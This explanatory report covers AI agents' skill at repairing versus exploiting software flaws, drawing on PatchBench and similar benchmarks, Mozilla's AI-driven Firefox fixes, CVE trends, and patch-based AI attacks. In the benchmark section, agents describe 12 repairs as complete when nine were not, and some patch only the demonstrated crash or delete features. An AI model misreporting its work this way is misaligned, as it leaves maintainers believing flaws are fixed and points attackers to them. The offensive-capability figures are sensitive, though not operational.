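PatchBench measures how often AI agents make the error that CSET described, which is to block the demonstrated attack without fixing the underlying mistake. Shen and colleagues took 213 past flaws from C and C++ programs, moved them into newer versions of the same programs and altered the surrounding code so that an agent couldn't reuse a patch it remembered. Remembered patches were a concern because about a quarter of the patches that agents wrote for an older benchmark were extremely similar to the developers' own.

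Each agent received an input that crashed the program and had to repair the cause. Shen and colleagues then used fuzzing to generate other inputs that triggered the same flaw. They also ran harmless inputs and compared the results with those of a version they had repaired by hand.

| Agent | Stops the original crash | Also stops the related crashes | Properly fixed: also keeps the program working |
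|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% | 76% | 57% |
| Atlantis (first in DARPA's final) | 92% | 71% | 48% |
| Buttercup (second) | 72% | 58% | 43% |
| RoboDuck (third) | 47% | 40% | 30% |

Codex would have looked almost perfect if testers had checked only whether its patches stopped the original crash. Of the 81 failed Codex patches that did stop it, 41 added a check near the point where the program crashed, although the mistake was somewhere else. Other patches changed the program's results or removed a feature. Buttercup stopped one crash in nDPI, a tool for analysing network traffic, by deleting the code that read details of encrypted connections.

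When Shen and colleagues raised the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task, Codex's success rate at repair rose only from 59.2% to 61.5%. In AISI's attack tests, by contrast, success kept rising with each doubling of the budget. The tests used different models and tasks, but they suggest that extra computation may currently improve attack more than repair.

Shen and colleagues deliberately chose flaws whose cause lay away from the point of the crash. Agents would probably do better on ordinary flaws, but the problem also appeared in DARPA's contest, which did not select flaws this way. Zhang, Park and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two simple repair agents with an early-2025 model. On manual review, 38% of one agent's patches and 46% of the other's were wrong, although all had passed the automatic checks. Atlantis did better, with 84% of its patches accepted.

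Some high repair scores may also reflect copying. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 13 benchmarks and datasets and found that none fully controlled what an agent could access. An agent that can read a project's version history may find the developers' original fix there.

Heldt and colleagues looked for incomplete repairs by trying other exploits after the first one stopped working. At least one other exploit succeeded in 92 of 524 test intervals, or 18%. An interval is a period between tests in which nobody changed the software. Some intervals fell in the middle of a repair, so the figure is not a failure rate for finished patches.

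Heldt and colleagues also ran contests in which an attacking agent could read the defender's changes and respond. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. This result is not decisive, because the attacker also won if the repair broke the program, and the rounds were not independent because the same sessions continued from one to the next. They examined only five rounds in detail. In one, the repair stopped the original exploit, but the attacker read the new code and found a way round the repair.

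Agents were often wrong about whether their own repairs had worked. In the nonpublic environments, agents described 12 repairs as complete, but nine of these received less than full marks. An incompletely patched flaw may be worse than one the software maker knowingly leaves for later, because the maker thinks it is fixed and the published patch points attackers to it.

### Detection, exploitation and repair scored separately

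Finding a flaw, exploiting it and repairing it are different skills, and a single score may not show which has improved. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on each skill, using 40 flaws in 25 real systems. Companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485 for these flaws. With up to three attempts per task, the best scores were 12.5% for detection, 67.5% for exploitation and 90% for repair, each achieved by a different agent or group of tied agents.

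The three figures don't show that defence was ahead in 2025. Agents received a description of the flaw when they had to exploit or repair it, but not when they had to detect it. Detection also required a working exploit as proof. A patch had to stop only one prepared exploit and pass checks that the system still worked. PatchBench suggests some of the successful patches would have failed a stricter test.

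The software around a model also affected whether it appeared stronger at attack or repair. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited 57.5% of the flaws and patched 87.5%. In a simpler agent the researchers built, the same model exploited 67.5% and patched 60%. Claude Code's tools are designed for editing programs, which probably helped with repair. Giving a model better tools for writing exploits might have the opposite effect.

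In *CyberGym-E2E*, Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with newer agents, using 920 real flaws from 139 open-source projects. Agents had to find a flaw, prove it with an input that triggered it, and then patch it. Patching was again the easier task, and agents often succeeded at it, while finding and proving flaws remained difficult. The checks on patches included tests written by the projects' own developers. These are better than only checking that a single crash no longer occurs, but they can still miss changes in a program's behaviour.

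*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests the attacking side with 344 past flaws in the Linux kernel and the JavaScript engines of Chrome (V8) and Firefox. Agents had to produce an input that triggered each flaw, but did not have to take control of the system or repair anything. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 58% of the flaws and the open model GLM-5 on about 4%. The work also led to the discovery of two previously unknown flaws in V8, which is some evidence that the benchmark measures a skill that matters outside it. OpenAI has since adopted it for testing newer models.

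GLM-5's result suggests that open models were well behind on the hardest targets. GLM-5.3 was almost as good as Opus 5 at attacking in Heldt and colleagues' environments, but those tasks were different, so it's unclear how much the gap has narrowed.

Epoch AI's combined index estimates how hard each test is as well as how capable each model is, so it can compare models that took different tests. This was useful because the best models already scored close to the maximum on several older tests, which hid the differences between them. The index put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend, mainly on tests of exploitation, and GPT-5.5 only about two or three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models equal because they had seen results for an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one Anthropic gave to defenders in April.

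Only one test in the index was specifically about defence, and it measured how well models write rules for detecting intruders, not how well they repair software. So the index is good evidence that AI has become better at building exploits, but it can't show whether repair has kept up. Epoch AI noted in June that no public test of finding flaws in source code was still hard enough to distinguish the best models. CWE-bench partly fills that gap, but a failure there could mean that the agent missed the flaw or that it wrote a bad patch.

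### From a test score to an advantage

Controlled tests are good at measuring what a model can do under equal conditions, because researchers can hold the flaw, the time limit and the tools constant. Real attackers and defenders rarely work under equal conditions, and the differences in their conditions can matter more than the model's test scores.

In Heldt and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 successfully attacked 201 of 209 published flaws and repaired 178. Suppose that all the flaws were in one program and that both sides used this model. The attacker could use only 23 to 31 flaws if the defender moved first, every successful repair was complete and everyone installed the patches. If the attacker moved first, it could use 201 flaws until users installed the patches. Against users who never installed them, it could use 201 whichever side moved first. The outcome therefore also depends on who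 starts first and how long real users take to update, which none of the tests measures.

Attackers can also choose their targets. Opus 4.7 succeeded in all 20 attacks on flaws in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it, but repaired only 11 of them. This gap of 45 percentage points is twice the model's average across all the flaws. An attacker could concentrate on these flaws, while a defender would have to deal with every kind. In two separate sets of cryptographic tasks, repair scored well above attack, so an attacker with these models would do better to choose other targets. An average over many tasks therefore understates the advantage of an attacker who knows where repair is weak.

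Other features of the tests may exaggerate the danger. AISI's practice networks had no defenders, and most of the tests here let agents read the source code. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that results from tests with source code don't reliably apply to systems whose code attackers can't see. These tests may therefore understate how much defenders of private code gain from having access to the source.

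## What large AI scanning campaigns have found in maintained software

If flaws are running out anywhere, discoveries should decline first in programs that defenders scan repeatedly with the best models and repair quickly. Firefox is the best-documented example. Mozilla's monthly security fixes rose more than tenfold in spring 2026. By late November the rate had fallen by almost half from its peak, but Mozilla was still fixing flaws roughly ten times as fast as in 2025. The fall could mean that Firefox's flaws are starting to run out, or it could reflect changes in how Mozilla searches for flaws and publishes fixes.

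### How Firefox reached 423 fixes in a month

Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security flaws in Firefox in a typical month of 2025, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. It fixed 60 to 70 in both February and March 2026, and 423 in April.

In Mozilla's earlier experiments with language models, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 raised so many false alarms that nobody could check them all. Results improved once models could run tests as well as read code. In February Anthropic sent Mozilla a first batch of flaws. After fixing them, Mozilla built its own scanning system on top of its fuzzing infrastructure. The model has to produce a test that makes the browser fail, which filters out most false alarms.

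Mozilla started by asking Claude Opus 4.6 to look for ways out of the sandbox, which separates a web page's code from the rest of the computer. Mozilla then ran many copies of the model in parallel, each assigned a single file. When Mythos Preview arrived, Mozilla could put it straight into the existing system.

Of the 423 flaws that Mozilla fixed in April, 271 were found by Mythos Preview and fixed in Firefox 150. People outside Mozilla reported another 41, and Mozilla found the other 111 itself. About a third of those 111 were also found by Mythos Preview but fixed in other releases, a third were found by other models in the same system, and a third were found by fuzzing and other older methods. Mythos Preview therefore found about 308 of the 423. The remaining 115 or so would still have been more than four times the number fixed in a normal month in 2025.

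Of the 271 flaws in Firefox 150, Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Of those it has described publicly, one was 15 years old and another was 20. Mozilla rates a flaw by the kind of failure it causes and doesn't usually build an exploit to check that an attacker could use it. An attacker also normally needs at least one more flaw to get out of the sandbox, so the high-severity count doesn't show how many ways there were to break into a computer.

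Outside researchers had escaped the sandbox several times in recent years with the same technique. Mozilla had responded by changing the browser's design to block the technique everywhere, instead of fixing each case. Mozilla saw in its logs that the models tried the technique many times and failed. This supports the argument for removing whole bug classes, since a stronger model gained nothing by searching for flaws that the design had ruled out.

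### What later scans found

OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026), Mozilla rated them high severity, and OpenAI sent suggested fixes with its reports. Mozilla's October totals probably already include some of these flaws. Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026) credits at least six high-severity flaws to an OpenAI researcher but doesn't name the tool used.

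Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed 167 flaws. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) lists 108 as high severity, 52 as moderate and seven as low. The latest release, Firefox 161, came out on 24 November and fixed 110 flaws, according to *Mozilla、「Firefox 161」を正式リリース* (2026) on the Japanese software news site 窓の杜.

Mozilla now publishes a new version every two weeks, so weekly rates are a fairer way to compare these releases with April's total.

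| Period | Security fixes | Fixes per week |
|---|---|---|
| Typical month in 2025 | 20–30 | 5–7 |
| February and March 2026 | 60–70 a month | 14–17 |
| April 2026 | 423 | 99 |
| Firefox 159 (two weeks to 27 October) | 167 | 84 |
| Firefox 161 (two weeks to 24 November) | 110 | 55 |

The last two rows leave out the small updates that Mozilla releases between versions. These updates seem to make little difference, since Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 160.0.1* (2026) lists only two flaws.

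The weekly rate fell by 44% between April and late November. Two releases are not enough to establish a trend, especially since flaws arrive in batches. If OpenAI sent many of its 81 reports in time for Firefox 158 and 159, the October rate would have been unusually high, and the November drop would mean only that Mozilla had worked through the batch.

The share of high-severity flaws hardly changed in six months, from 66% of the Mythos Preview finds in Firefox 150 to 65% of the fixes in Firefox 159. That share should have fallen if defenders were running out of severe flaws to find.

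### Why the published counts mislead

Counting CVE entries for Firefox would give very different results from counting fixed flaws, because Mozilla has changed how it lists the flaws it finds itself. It used to group many memory flaws under one entry, and three entries for Firefox 150 together covered 316 flaws. Mozilla now publishes a separate entry for each flaw, so a release with half as many fixes can have far more entries.

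Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, explain that Mozilla made the change partly because the rules for CVE entries may change. They warn that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security, because software makers don't have to list flaws they discover internally. A browser with few entries may therefore have other flaws that its maker hasn't published.

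The faster release cycle, which began in September, can mislead in the opposite direction. Firefox 161 had 110 fixes, almost three quarters fewer than April's 423, but most of the difference is because the first figure covers two weeks and the second a month. Mozilla published Firefox 158, 159, 160 and 161 exactly two weeks apart, and OpenNET's *Релиз Firefox 161* (2026) gives 8 December as the date for the next version.

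The number of fixes also depends on how many flaws Mozilla's engineers have time to repair. More than 100 people contributed code to the spring campaign. *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese article based on foreign press reports, reports that security fixes took up 27% of the Firefox team's engineering effort by November, compared with about 10% a year earlier. If scans find more flaws than engineers can repair, the number of fixes will stay level even as fewer flaws remain undiscovered.

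If the 27% figure is right, Mozilla's effort on security rose less than threefold while its fixes rose about tenfold, so each fix took less than a third of the effort it used to. Test cases and suggested patches from AI may explain part of the gain in efficiency, and so may a larger share of simple flaws. The gain suggests that repair can expand further than Sistany's argument about bottlenecks implies, at least in a well-staffed project with free access to the best models.

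### curl, Chrome and Linux

The curl result looks much more like depletion. Several AI scanners had already examined the code when Mythos Preview found its one low-severity flaw. According to Epoch AI, curl's lead maintainer said publicly that he saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found flaws at a more advanced level than the earlier tools.

Mozilla had also used AI scanning before Mythos Preview, but the new model still found 271 flaws in Firefox. Firefox is far larger than curl and has many interacting parts, and Mozilla's earlier scans had covered only some of it. A small program that does one job is easier to scan completely. The results for curl therefore suggest that defenders can find nearly all the flaws current models can find in a program of its size, but they don't show that defenders can soon do the same for a browser.

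何 reports that Google fixed a record 429 flaws in Chrome in June, slightly more than Mozilla fixed in April. Security NEXT listed a later Chrome update in late October that fixed 52, four of them critical. This doesn't show a decline, because Google issues several updates a month and the June figure is the total for all of them. Security NEXT also listed a macOS update with almost 300 fixes, so large numbers of fixes are not limited to browsers.

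The figures for the Linux kernel are harder to interpret. EconoTimes reports that GPT-6 Cyber "reproduced" 1,724 kernel vulnerabilities and built working exploits for 948 of them, each of which could give an ordinary user greater control of the computer. Reproducing a flaw means triggering it in a test, and the flaw may already be public, so 1,724 is not a count of new discoveries, although earlier news coverage credited the model with finding hundreds of serious new flaws in Linux. The figures are better evidence that the model can exploit flaws, since it built working exploits for 55% of those it reproduced.

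If GPT-6 Cyber really found hundreds of serious new flaws in Linux, the kernel is in a far worse state than curl, despite decades of expert inspection.

### The rise across the software industry

Epoch AI counted CVE entries from 21 notable organisations that had used Mythos Preview to search their software for flaws. The number of flaws rated high or critical was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI expected these figures to grow, because flaws can be published months after they are discovered. The figures may also leave out many flaws, since an organisation that grouped its flaws as Mozilla did would add only a few entries for hundreds of repairs.

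In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing how fast people find flaws and which types they find. The total number of newly published flaws rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to *Google* (Greig, 2026), a news report on the analysis.

Greig adds that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had counted more than 67,000 new CVEs in 2026 by late September, and that experts projected 96,000 for the whole year. That would be twice the 48,000 published in 2025. In *AI Vulnerability Finding*, Schneier (2026) relays a social media estimate that a year at this pace would expand the all-time CVE catalogue by about a quarter.

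The newest AI models can't be responsible for all of this growth. Submissions to the US government's vulnerability database rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. In the first three months of 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, they were a third higher than a year earlier. Many of this year's flaws are also in products from a handful of companies, including Oracle and the router maker Totolink, so the rising total partly reflects where people have started to look.

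At least some of the flaws AI finds are serious. In *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, Markovic (2026) reports that half of the AI-discovered flaws Google analysed allow remote code execution, meaning an attacker can run commands on someone else's machine. Researchers may be more likely to publicise AI's role when a find is impressive, which would push that share up.

CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* reports an analysis by the security company VulnCheck, which found that attackers were no more or less likely to exploit AI-discovered flaws than others in the first half of 2026. Exploitation is rising overall, however. Google counted 141 flaws that were published and exploited between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The annual rate is about two thirds higher, a smaller increase than the projected doubling in published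 flaws. Google attributed the rise mainly to attackers quickly exploiting serious flaws, not to a surge in new zero-days.

These totals don't show whether the flaws are running out. A rising count means that people are removing flaws faster, which is good for software whose users install the fixes, but the count would look the same whether a tenth or nine tenths of the flaws were gone.

### Better models, more money or unexamined code

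Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak increased spending on vulnerability searches at the same time as the models improved, so Epoch AI could not tell how much of the jump at the 21 organisations it studied came from better models. A third possible explanation is Chauvin's point that most of the code had never been searched before.

Mozilla's scans of Firefox offer some evidence that better models improve results. Mozilla kept much the same scanning system when it changed from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, and reported that each new model was better at finding flaws, proving them with a test and explaining them. Amazon Web Services, another partner in Project Glasswing, also found Mythos Preview better than previous models, including on some of its most thoroughly tested code. Neither company published a comparison of the models at equal spending, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

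Cheaper labour also contributed to the results. Palo Alto Networks said that the leading models, including OpenAI's, did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (paying experts to try to break into a system) in under three weeks. If several companies' models could do this, much of the benefit came from replacing scarce experts with computation rather than from one exceptional model. The number of Firefox fixes had also more than doubled in February and March, before Mozilla's large campaign with Mythos Preview.

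A new method can find many easy flaws in a program even after an older method has removed most of those it could detect. Mozilla had fuzzed Firefox for years and paid outsiders to report flaws, but fuzzers are bad at finding ways out of the sandbox. Mozilla says that AI covers this part of the browser much more thoroughly. The code was old and well tested, but nobody had looked for flaws in it with AI on a large scale.

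All three causes probably contributed. Better models and a better scanning system seem to have mattered most in Firefox, which already had a strong security team. In neglected software, almost any scan would have found something, so money and attention probably mattered more. curl also fits this explanation, since several AI scanners had already found the easy bugs.

If the spike in finds came mainly from searching unexamined code, it should fade once defenders have scanned that code, even if models keep improving. If it came mainly from spending, the number of finds should rise and fall with the budget. If it came from better models, each major new model should produce another spike in code that defenders have already scanned. GPT-6 Cyber's 81 finds in Firefox are a smaller second spike, which fits a mixture of better models and fewer vulnerabilities left to find. The second spike may also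 have been smaller because OpenAI spent less on the search or covered less of the browser.

### Whether Mythos Preview found most of the severe flaws

Chauvin guessed that Mythos Preview and earlier tools had found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the reviewed code. The guess rests partly on results from an older benchmark, eyeballvul, which suggested that severe flaws tend to be superficial. A different model later searched Firefox, which allows a rough test of the guess.

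Mythos Preview found 180 high-severity flaws in Firefox 150, and a second search, by GPT-6 Cyber, found 81. If the first search found 70–80% of the high-severity flaws and nothing else changed before the second, between 45 and 77 should have remained, fewer than GPT-6 Cyber found. A second search that found the same share of the remaining flaws would have found between 36 and 54.

The two results can also be used to estimate how many severe flaws Firefox had. The second search found 81 flaws, 45% as many as the 180 found by the first. If each search found the same share of the flaws then present, the first found 55% of them and left 45%. Firefox would have had about 327 severe flaws at the start and about 66 after both searches. This is a variant of Geer's frog-counting method in which the first catch is removed instead of being put back.

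These assumptions are certainly wrong in detail. GPT-6 Cyber is a newer model, so it may find a larger share. It could also find flaws in code that Mozilla had added since April. Either would make the estimate of 55% too low. But Mozilla kept removing flaws between the two searches, which left fewer for GPT-6 Cyber to find and would make 55% too high.

Chauvin also counted what earlier models and other tools had found, which makes his estimate easier to defend. Mozilla fixed about 550 flaws of all kinds between February and April. If two thirds were severe, as in the Mythos Preview batch, about 365 severe flaws were fixed. If those were 70–80% of all the severe flaws, between 90 and 155 remained, enough to include the 81 that GPT-6 Cyber found.

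Even that number is hard to reconcile with the autumn releases. Firefox 159 fixed 108 high-severity flaws, and Firefox 158 fixed at least 20. If Firefox 161 had the same mix of severities as Firefox 159, it fixed about 70 more. The total for these three releases would then be almost 200, without counting Firefox 160 or anything Mozilla fixed between May and September. As a claim about all of Firefox in April, 70–80% is therefore probably too high, unless many of these flaws were in newer code.

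However, Chauvin wrote only about code that Mythos Preview had reviewed. Soon after the April campaign, Mozilla said that it was mostly scanning files and functions that people and automated signals had picked out, and that it had not found all the old flaws. Later finds may have come from parts of the browser that no model had examined in April. If so, the estimate could still be right for the files Mythos Preview reviewed, but it would be a poor guide to the whole browser's safety.

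His related prediction, that no later model will find as many old flaws as Mythos Preview did, has held up better. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 flaws in Firefox, well below Mythos Preview's 271. The prediction is harder to check for Linux, because there is no comparable Mythos Preview figure to set against the hundreds of new flaws reported. It could also come true even if the total number of flaws found does not fall, because each model will find a smaller share as more companies scan with more models.

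### What depletion would look like in the data

A clear test would keep the code and the search the same. Suppose Mozilla set aside a copy of Firefox from April and spent $50,000 each quarter scanning it with the same model, repairing every flaw found before the next scan. If successive scans found 100, 30 and nine flaws, each would be finding 70% of what remained, and about four would be left for that model to find.

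Mozilla could then give the same copy to a stronger model. If the stronger model found only a few more flaws, the supply of flaws would be almost exhausted. If it found 60, the first model would have run out only of flaws it could recognise. It is impossible to tell from the published campaigns which is true, because the code, the model and probably the budget all changed at once.

Firefox's long-term support versions already come close to providing this test. Mozilla still publishes security updates for Firefox 115, released in 2023, for users who can't move to newer versions. This branch receives mostly repairs rather than new features, so nearly every flaw Mozilla fixes in it must date from 2023 or earlier. If fixes for Firefox 115 fell steadily while Mozilla scanned as hard as before, that would be much better evidence that flaws are running out than a fall in the main version. Only severe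 flaws would make a fair comparison, because Mozilla may choose not to repair minor ones in such an old version.

Knowing when each flaw was introduced would help with the main version too. Ozment and Schechter could detect a decline in OpenBSD only because they traced each flaw back to the release that introduced it. Mozilla planned to scan new code as it is added, which should catch many flaws before they reach users. The total would then fall even if the number of old flaws stayed the same. Separate counts for old and new code would show how much of the improvement came from preventing new flaws and how much from depleting old ones.

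Software makers could also publish how many confirmed flaws they have not yet fixed. If Mozilla fixed 55 flaws a week and received 55 new reports, the number of fixes would reflect how many flaws its scans were finding. But if 1,000 confirmed flaws were waiting, that number would only reflect how fast its engineers worked. The size of the backlog matters even more for open-source projects with few maintainers, because an AI company may be able to report flaws much faster than volunteers can fix them.

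## What happens between a published patch and an updated system

Publishing a patch puts people who have not installed it at greater risk for a time, because attackers can study the patch to find the flaw in the old version. The risk depends on how quickly attackers can turn a patch into an exploit and how quickly users install it. During 2025 and 2026, attackers became faster and organisations fell further behind on updates.

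### How many known flaws organisations fix

The most widely used figures come from the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study by the American telecoms company Verizon. It looked at flaws in the KEV catalogue, which lists flaws that attackers are known to have used, so organisations had good reason to treat them as urgent. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

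Sistany adds that the share of flaws on which organisations had done nothing rose from 12% to 16%. They had fixed the remaining 58% on only some machines. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports that the figures cover more than 13,000 organisations and that the median organisation had 16 KEV flaws to patch in 2025, up from 11.

Qualys, which sells tools for managing software flaws, supplied Verizon with more than a billion records of repairs. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that when Qualys's customers closed a flaw, they took a median of nine days, the same as before. But the number of flaws, counted once for each affected computer, rose by 78%, from 295.8 million to 527.3 million. The share still open 28 days after a flaw entered the KEV catalogue rose from 27% to 35%.

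A team that had 100 items to deal with in 2024 and matched these averages would have closed 73 within 28 days and left 27 open. In 2025 it would have had 178 items, closed about 116 and left 62 open. It would have closed 59% more items, but its backlog would have more than doubled. The median of nine days doesn't show this because it counts only closed items. It also measures something different from Verizon's 43 days, which is the time until an organisation has fully dealt with a flaw. One forgotten server can prolong that time.

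Some organisations patch flaws before CISA lists them as exploited. They closed 63.7 million items this way in 2025, 30% more than the year before, but these early fixes fell from 16.6% to 12.1% of the total.

Verizon suggested that these figures may reflect a "speed of light" for patching, a limit on any process in which people have to check and approve each change. Abbasi concludes that extra staff and better tools for them can't close the gap, and that organisations need automatic repair. Qualys has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and its own figures show teams closing far more items than a year earlier, which doesn't look like a fixed limit. There is better evidence of a limit in the first week. According to Sistany, 60–70% of KEV flaws are still open after seven days, even in organisations with mature security programmes.

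The 78% rise may overstate how much harder patching became. The median organisation's count of KEV flaws rose by 45%, so part of the larger increase may reflect more computers in Qualys's records, or growth at a few very large organisations. One update can also close several items. The figures are good evidence that organisations fell behind in 2025, but they don't show that catching up is impossible.

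### Attacks built from patches

On 16 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described an AI system that attacked websites without a human operator. The system watched for patches to popular web software, worked out what each one fixed, wrote an exploit and used it. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google's analysts believe this is the first attack that AI carried out from beginning to end. Comments in the code were in Russian, but Google did not name a group or a government. Stolen data on the attackers' server suggested that they were mainly interested in French media, entertainment and education sites.

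Two months earlier, Google had said it had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system of this kind. In *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, Riley (2026) reports Google's explanation of why attackers might use AI to target patched flaws instead of searching for zero-days. A patch limits how much material they have to examine, whereas someone looking for a zero-day may have to search a whole program and still find nothing.

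So even if defenders use up the supply of zero-days, their repairs leave attackers with n-days to use against anyone who hasn't updated.

Another case from 2026 shows how little time users may have to update. In late August, attackers exploited two zero-days in PaperCut's print-management software. Riley reports that security researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day of the flaws becoming public. Four days after disclosure, attackers hit hundreds of organisations with exploits that they had probably also built using language models. They took control of one organisation's whole network within minutes.

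Many exploits that appear quickly are useless, however. Otto reports that hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of the 21 October patches for two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them. Counting published exploits therefore exaggerates the threat. The useless ones still take up defenders' time, because somebody has to work out which flaws attackers can use.

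Google found that autonomous attacks leave many traces, which makes them easier to detect. This helps organisations whose staff monitor their networks, but a small company may have no such staff. Attackers can also make their tools leave fewer traces as they gain experience.

### How much difference faster attacks make

In the second half of 2025, the time between the announcement of a flaw and its first use in attacks fell from weeks to days, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report*. The effect on an organisation depends on how quickly it already installed updates. The table shows how many days an attacker has a working exploit before the organisation updates.

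| Time the organisation takes to update | Exploit ready after 30 days | Exploit ready after 4 days | Exploit ready after 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 days | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 43 days | 13 | 39 | 42 |
| Never updates | No end | No end | No end |

An organisation that takes 43 days to install a patch is exposed for 13 days if attackers need 30 days to build an exploit, and for 39 days if they need four. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the organisation is exposed for only three more days. Even faster attacks would add little to its exposure, although AI may also let more attackers build exploits.

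A reasonably careful organisation that takes nine days to update was protected when attackers needed a month. Now that attacks come faster, it is exposed for most of those nine days, and it would have to update within about a day to regain that protection.

Fast updates don't help against flaws that attackers use before a patch exists. Pesoli and colleagues cite the security company VulnCheck, which counted 884 flaws whose first known exploitation was in 2025. Attackers used about 29% of these flaws on or before the day their CVE entries appeared. The first known attacks on the rest came later, so fast updates could have prevented at least some of the damage.

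### What AI explains and what it doesn't

Verizon's study examined more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. Among the breaches where investigators knew how the attackers got in, 31% began with an exploited software flaw, up from 20% a year earlier. This was the most common way in, and stolen or guessed passwords accounted for 13%.

Verizon's data end in November 2025, five months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the strongest models of 2026 can't have caused this rise. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, Verizon's researchers blame the rise more on organisations falling behind with patches than on attackers using AI, though they expect new models to make the problem worse.

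Attackers were already using AI in 2025, but mostly for familiar work. Verizon found that the median attacker in its data had used AI, or researched using it, for 15 known techniques. Less than 2.5% of its observations of AI-assisted malware involved techniques with at most one known earlier example. AI probably saved these attackers time without giving them many new abilities.

The evidence from autumn 2026 is more direct, because Google's investigators found the AI system on the attackers' server, together with data stolen from victims. The evidence of AI use is weaker for the PaperCut campaign, where investigators inferred that the attackers used language models, and weaker still where attacks merely increased while models were improving.

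Otto reports that Google recorded 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with a monthly rate of 11 earlier in the year and an average of eight a month in 2025. AI could explain the jump, but August may have been an unusual month, or investigators may have become better at noticing attacks. Google's September analysis did not attribute the year's rise in exploited flaws mainly to zero-days.

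The figures fit the rough transition that Chauvin forecast for 2026 and 2027. But patching fell from 38% to 26% before that period, so organisations were already behind when it began. Most of the patching problem would remain even if attackers stopped using AI.

### The cost of turning a report into a fix

Before users can install a patch, somebody has to check the report of the flaw, write the repair and release it. Pesoli and colleagues expect these stages to be the main constraint. Their full cost model divides a campaign into generating reports, checking them, showing how serious each flaw is, preparing repairs, and reviewing and releasing those repairs.

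In Anthropic's early work on Firefox, Claude Opus 4.6 examined nearly 6,000 files over two weeks, and Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports. Mozilla accepted 22 as genuine security flaws, so its engineers had to look at about five reports for each genuine flaw.

Nobody published how long the checks took, so Pesoli and colleagues assume half an hour to two hours per report, at $100–250 an hour. That gives a total of $5,600 to $56,000, or $255 to $2,545 for each genuine flaw. They also assume that the scan itself cost $5,000 to $20,000, or $227 to $909 per flaw. These are rough illustrations, but they show that checking the reports can easily cost as much as finding the flaws.

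Adding the later stages makes the cost of the scan look even smaller. The cost of each accepted fix is

(scanning + checking + preparing repairs + review and release) / number of genuine flaws

Suppose the scan cost $10,000, checking each of the 112 reports cost $150, and preparing, reviewing and releasing each of the 22 fixes cost $3,000. The campaign would then cost $92,800, or about $4,200 per fix. A free scan would reduce the total by 11%. Halving the $3,000 spent on each fix would reduce it by 36%.

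The same calculation shows that the bottleneck need not be permanent. If people's time is the main expense, AI that saves their time is especially valuable. Mozilla's later scanning system removes most false alarms, and each fix now takes much less effort. The ratio of five reports to one genuine flaw is therefore a poor guide to what a leading software maker can achieve in late 2026.

It may still be a fair guide to what volunteers face. If an open-source project received 112 reports and its only maintainer had five spare hours a week, checking them at an hour each would take more than 22 weeks, before any repairs. Pesoli and colleagues note that companies can budget for these hours, while many maintainers have to give up nights and weekends. They also warn that published campaigns come mostly from well-funded organisations, which have little reason to publicise failures.

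One proposal is that companies that scan open-source software should pay for checking the reports and preparing the fixes, and judge their success by the number of fixes accepted per hour of maintainers' time. A company could then not claim credit for 1,000 reports that nobody has time to read. Maintainers would still have to review each fix, and projects with no active maintainer would not benefit unless somebody took them over.

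### Known flaws that makers leave unfixed

Sistany is mainly concerned with flaws that makers know about when they release a product. Makers rarely calculate what share of known flaws they have fixed by then, and no public figures exist. Verizon's data are only indirectly comparable, because they measure how quickly users install finished patches. But Sistany argues that if organisations fully fix only 26% of flaws that attackers are already using, makers are unlikely to do better with flaws that only they know about.

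The comparison is suggestive, but makers and users face different problems. A maker can fix a flaw once for all its customers, while each user has to update many machines and may know little about the software. Mozilla's record shows that at least one maker can fix many flaws before anyone outside knows about them, but not that a typical maker does.

A flaw also takes more work to fix after release. Before release, the maker has to change only one version, but afterwards it may have to adapt the repair to several older versions, schedule an update and persuade customers to install it. A maker that postpones a repair to meet a deadline therefore creates more work for itself later.

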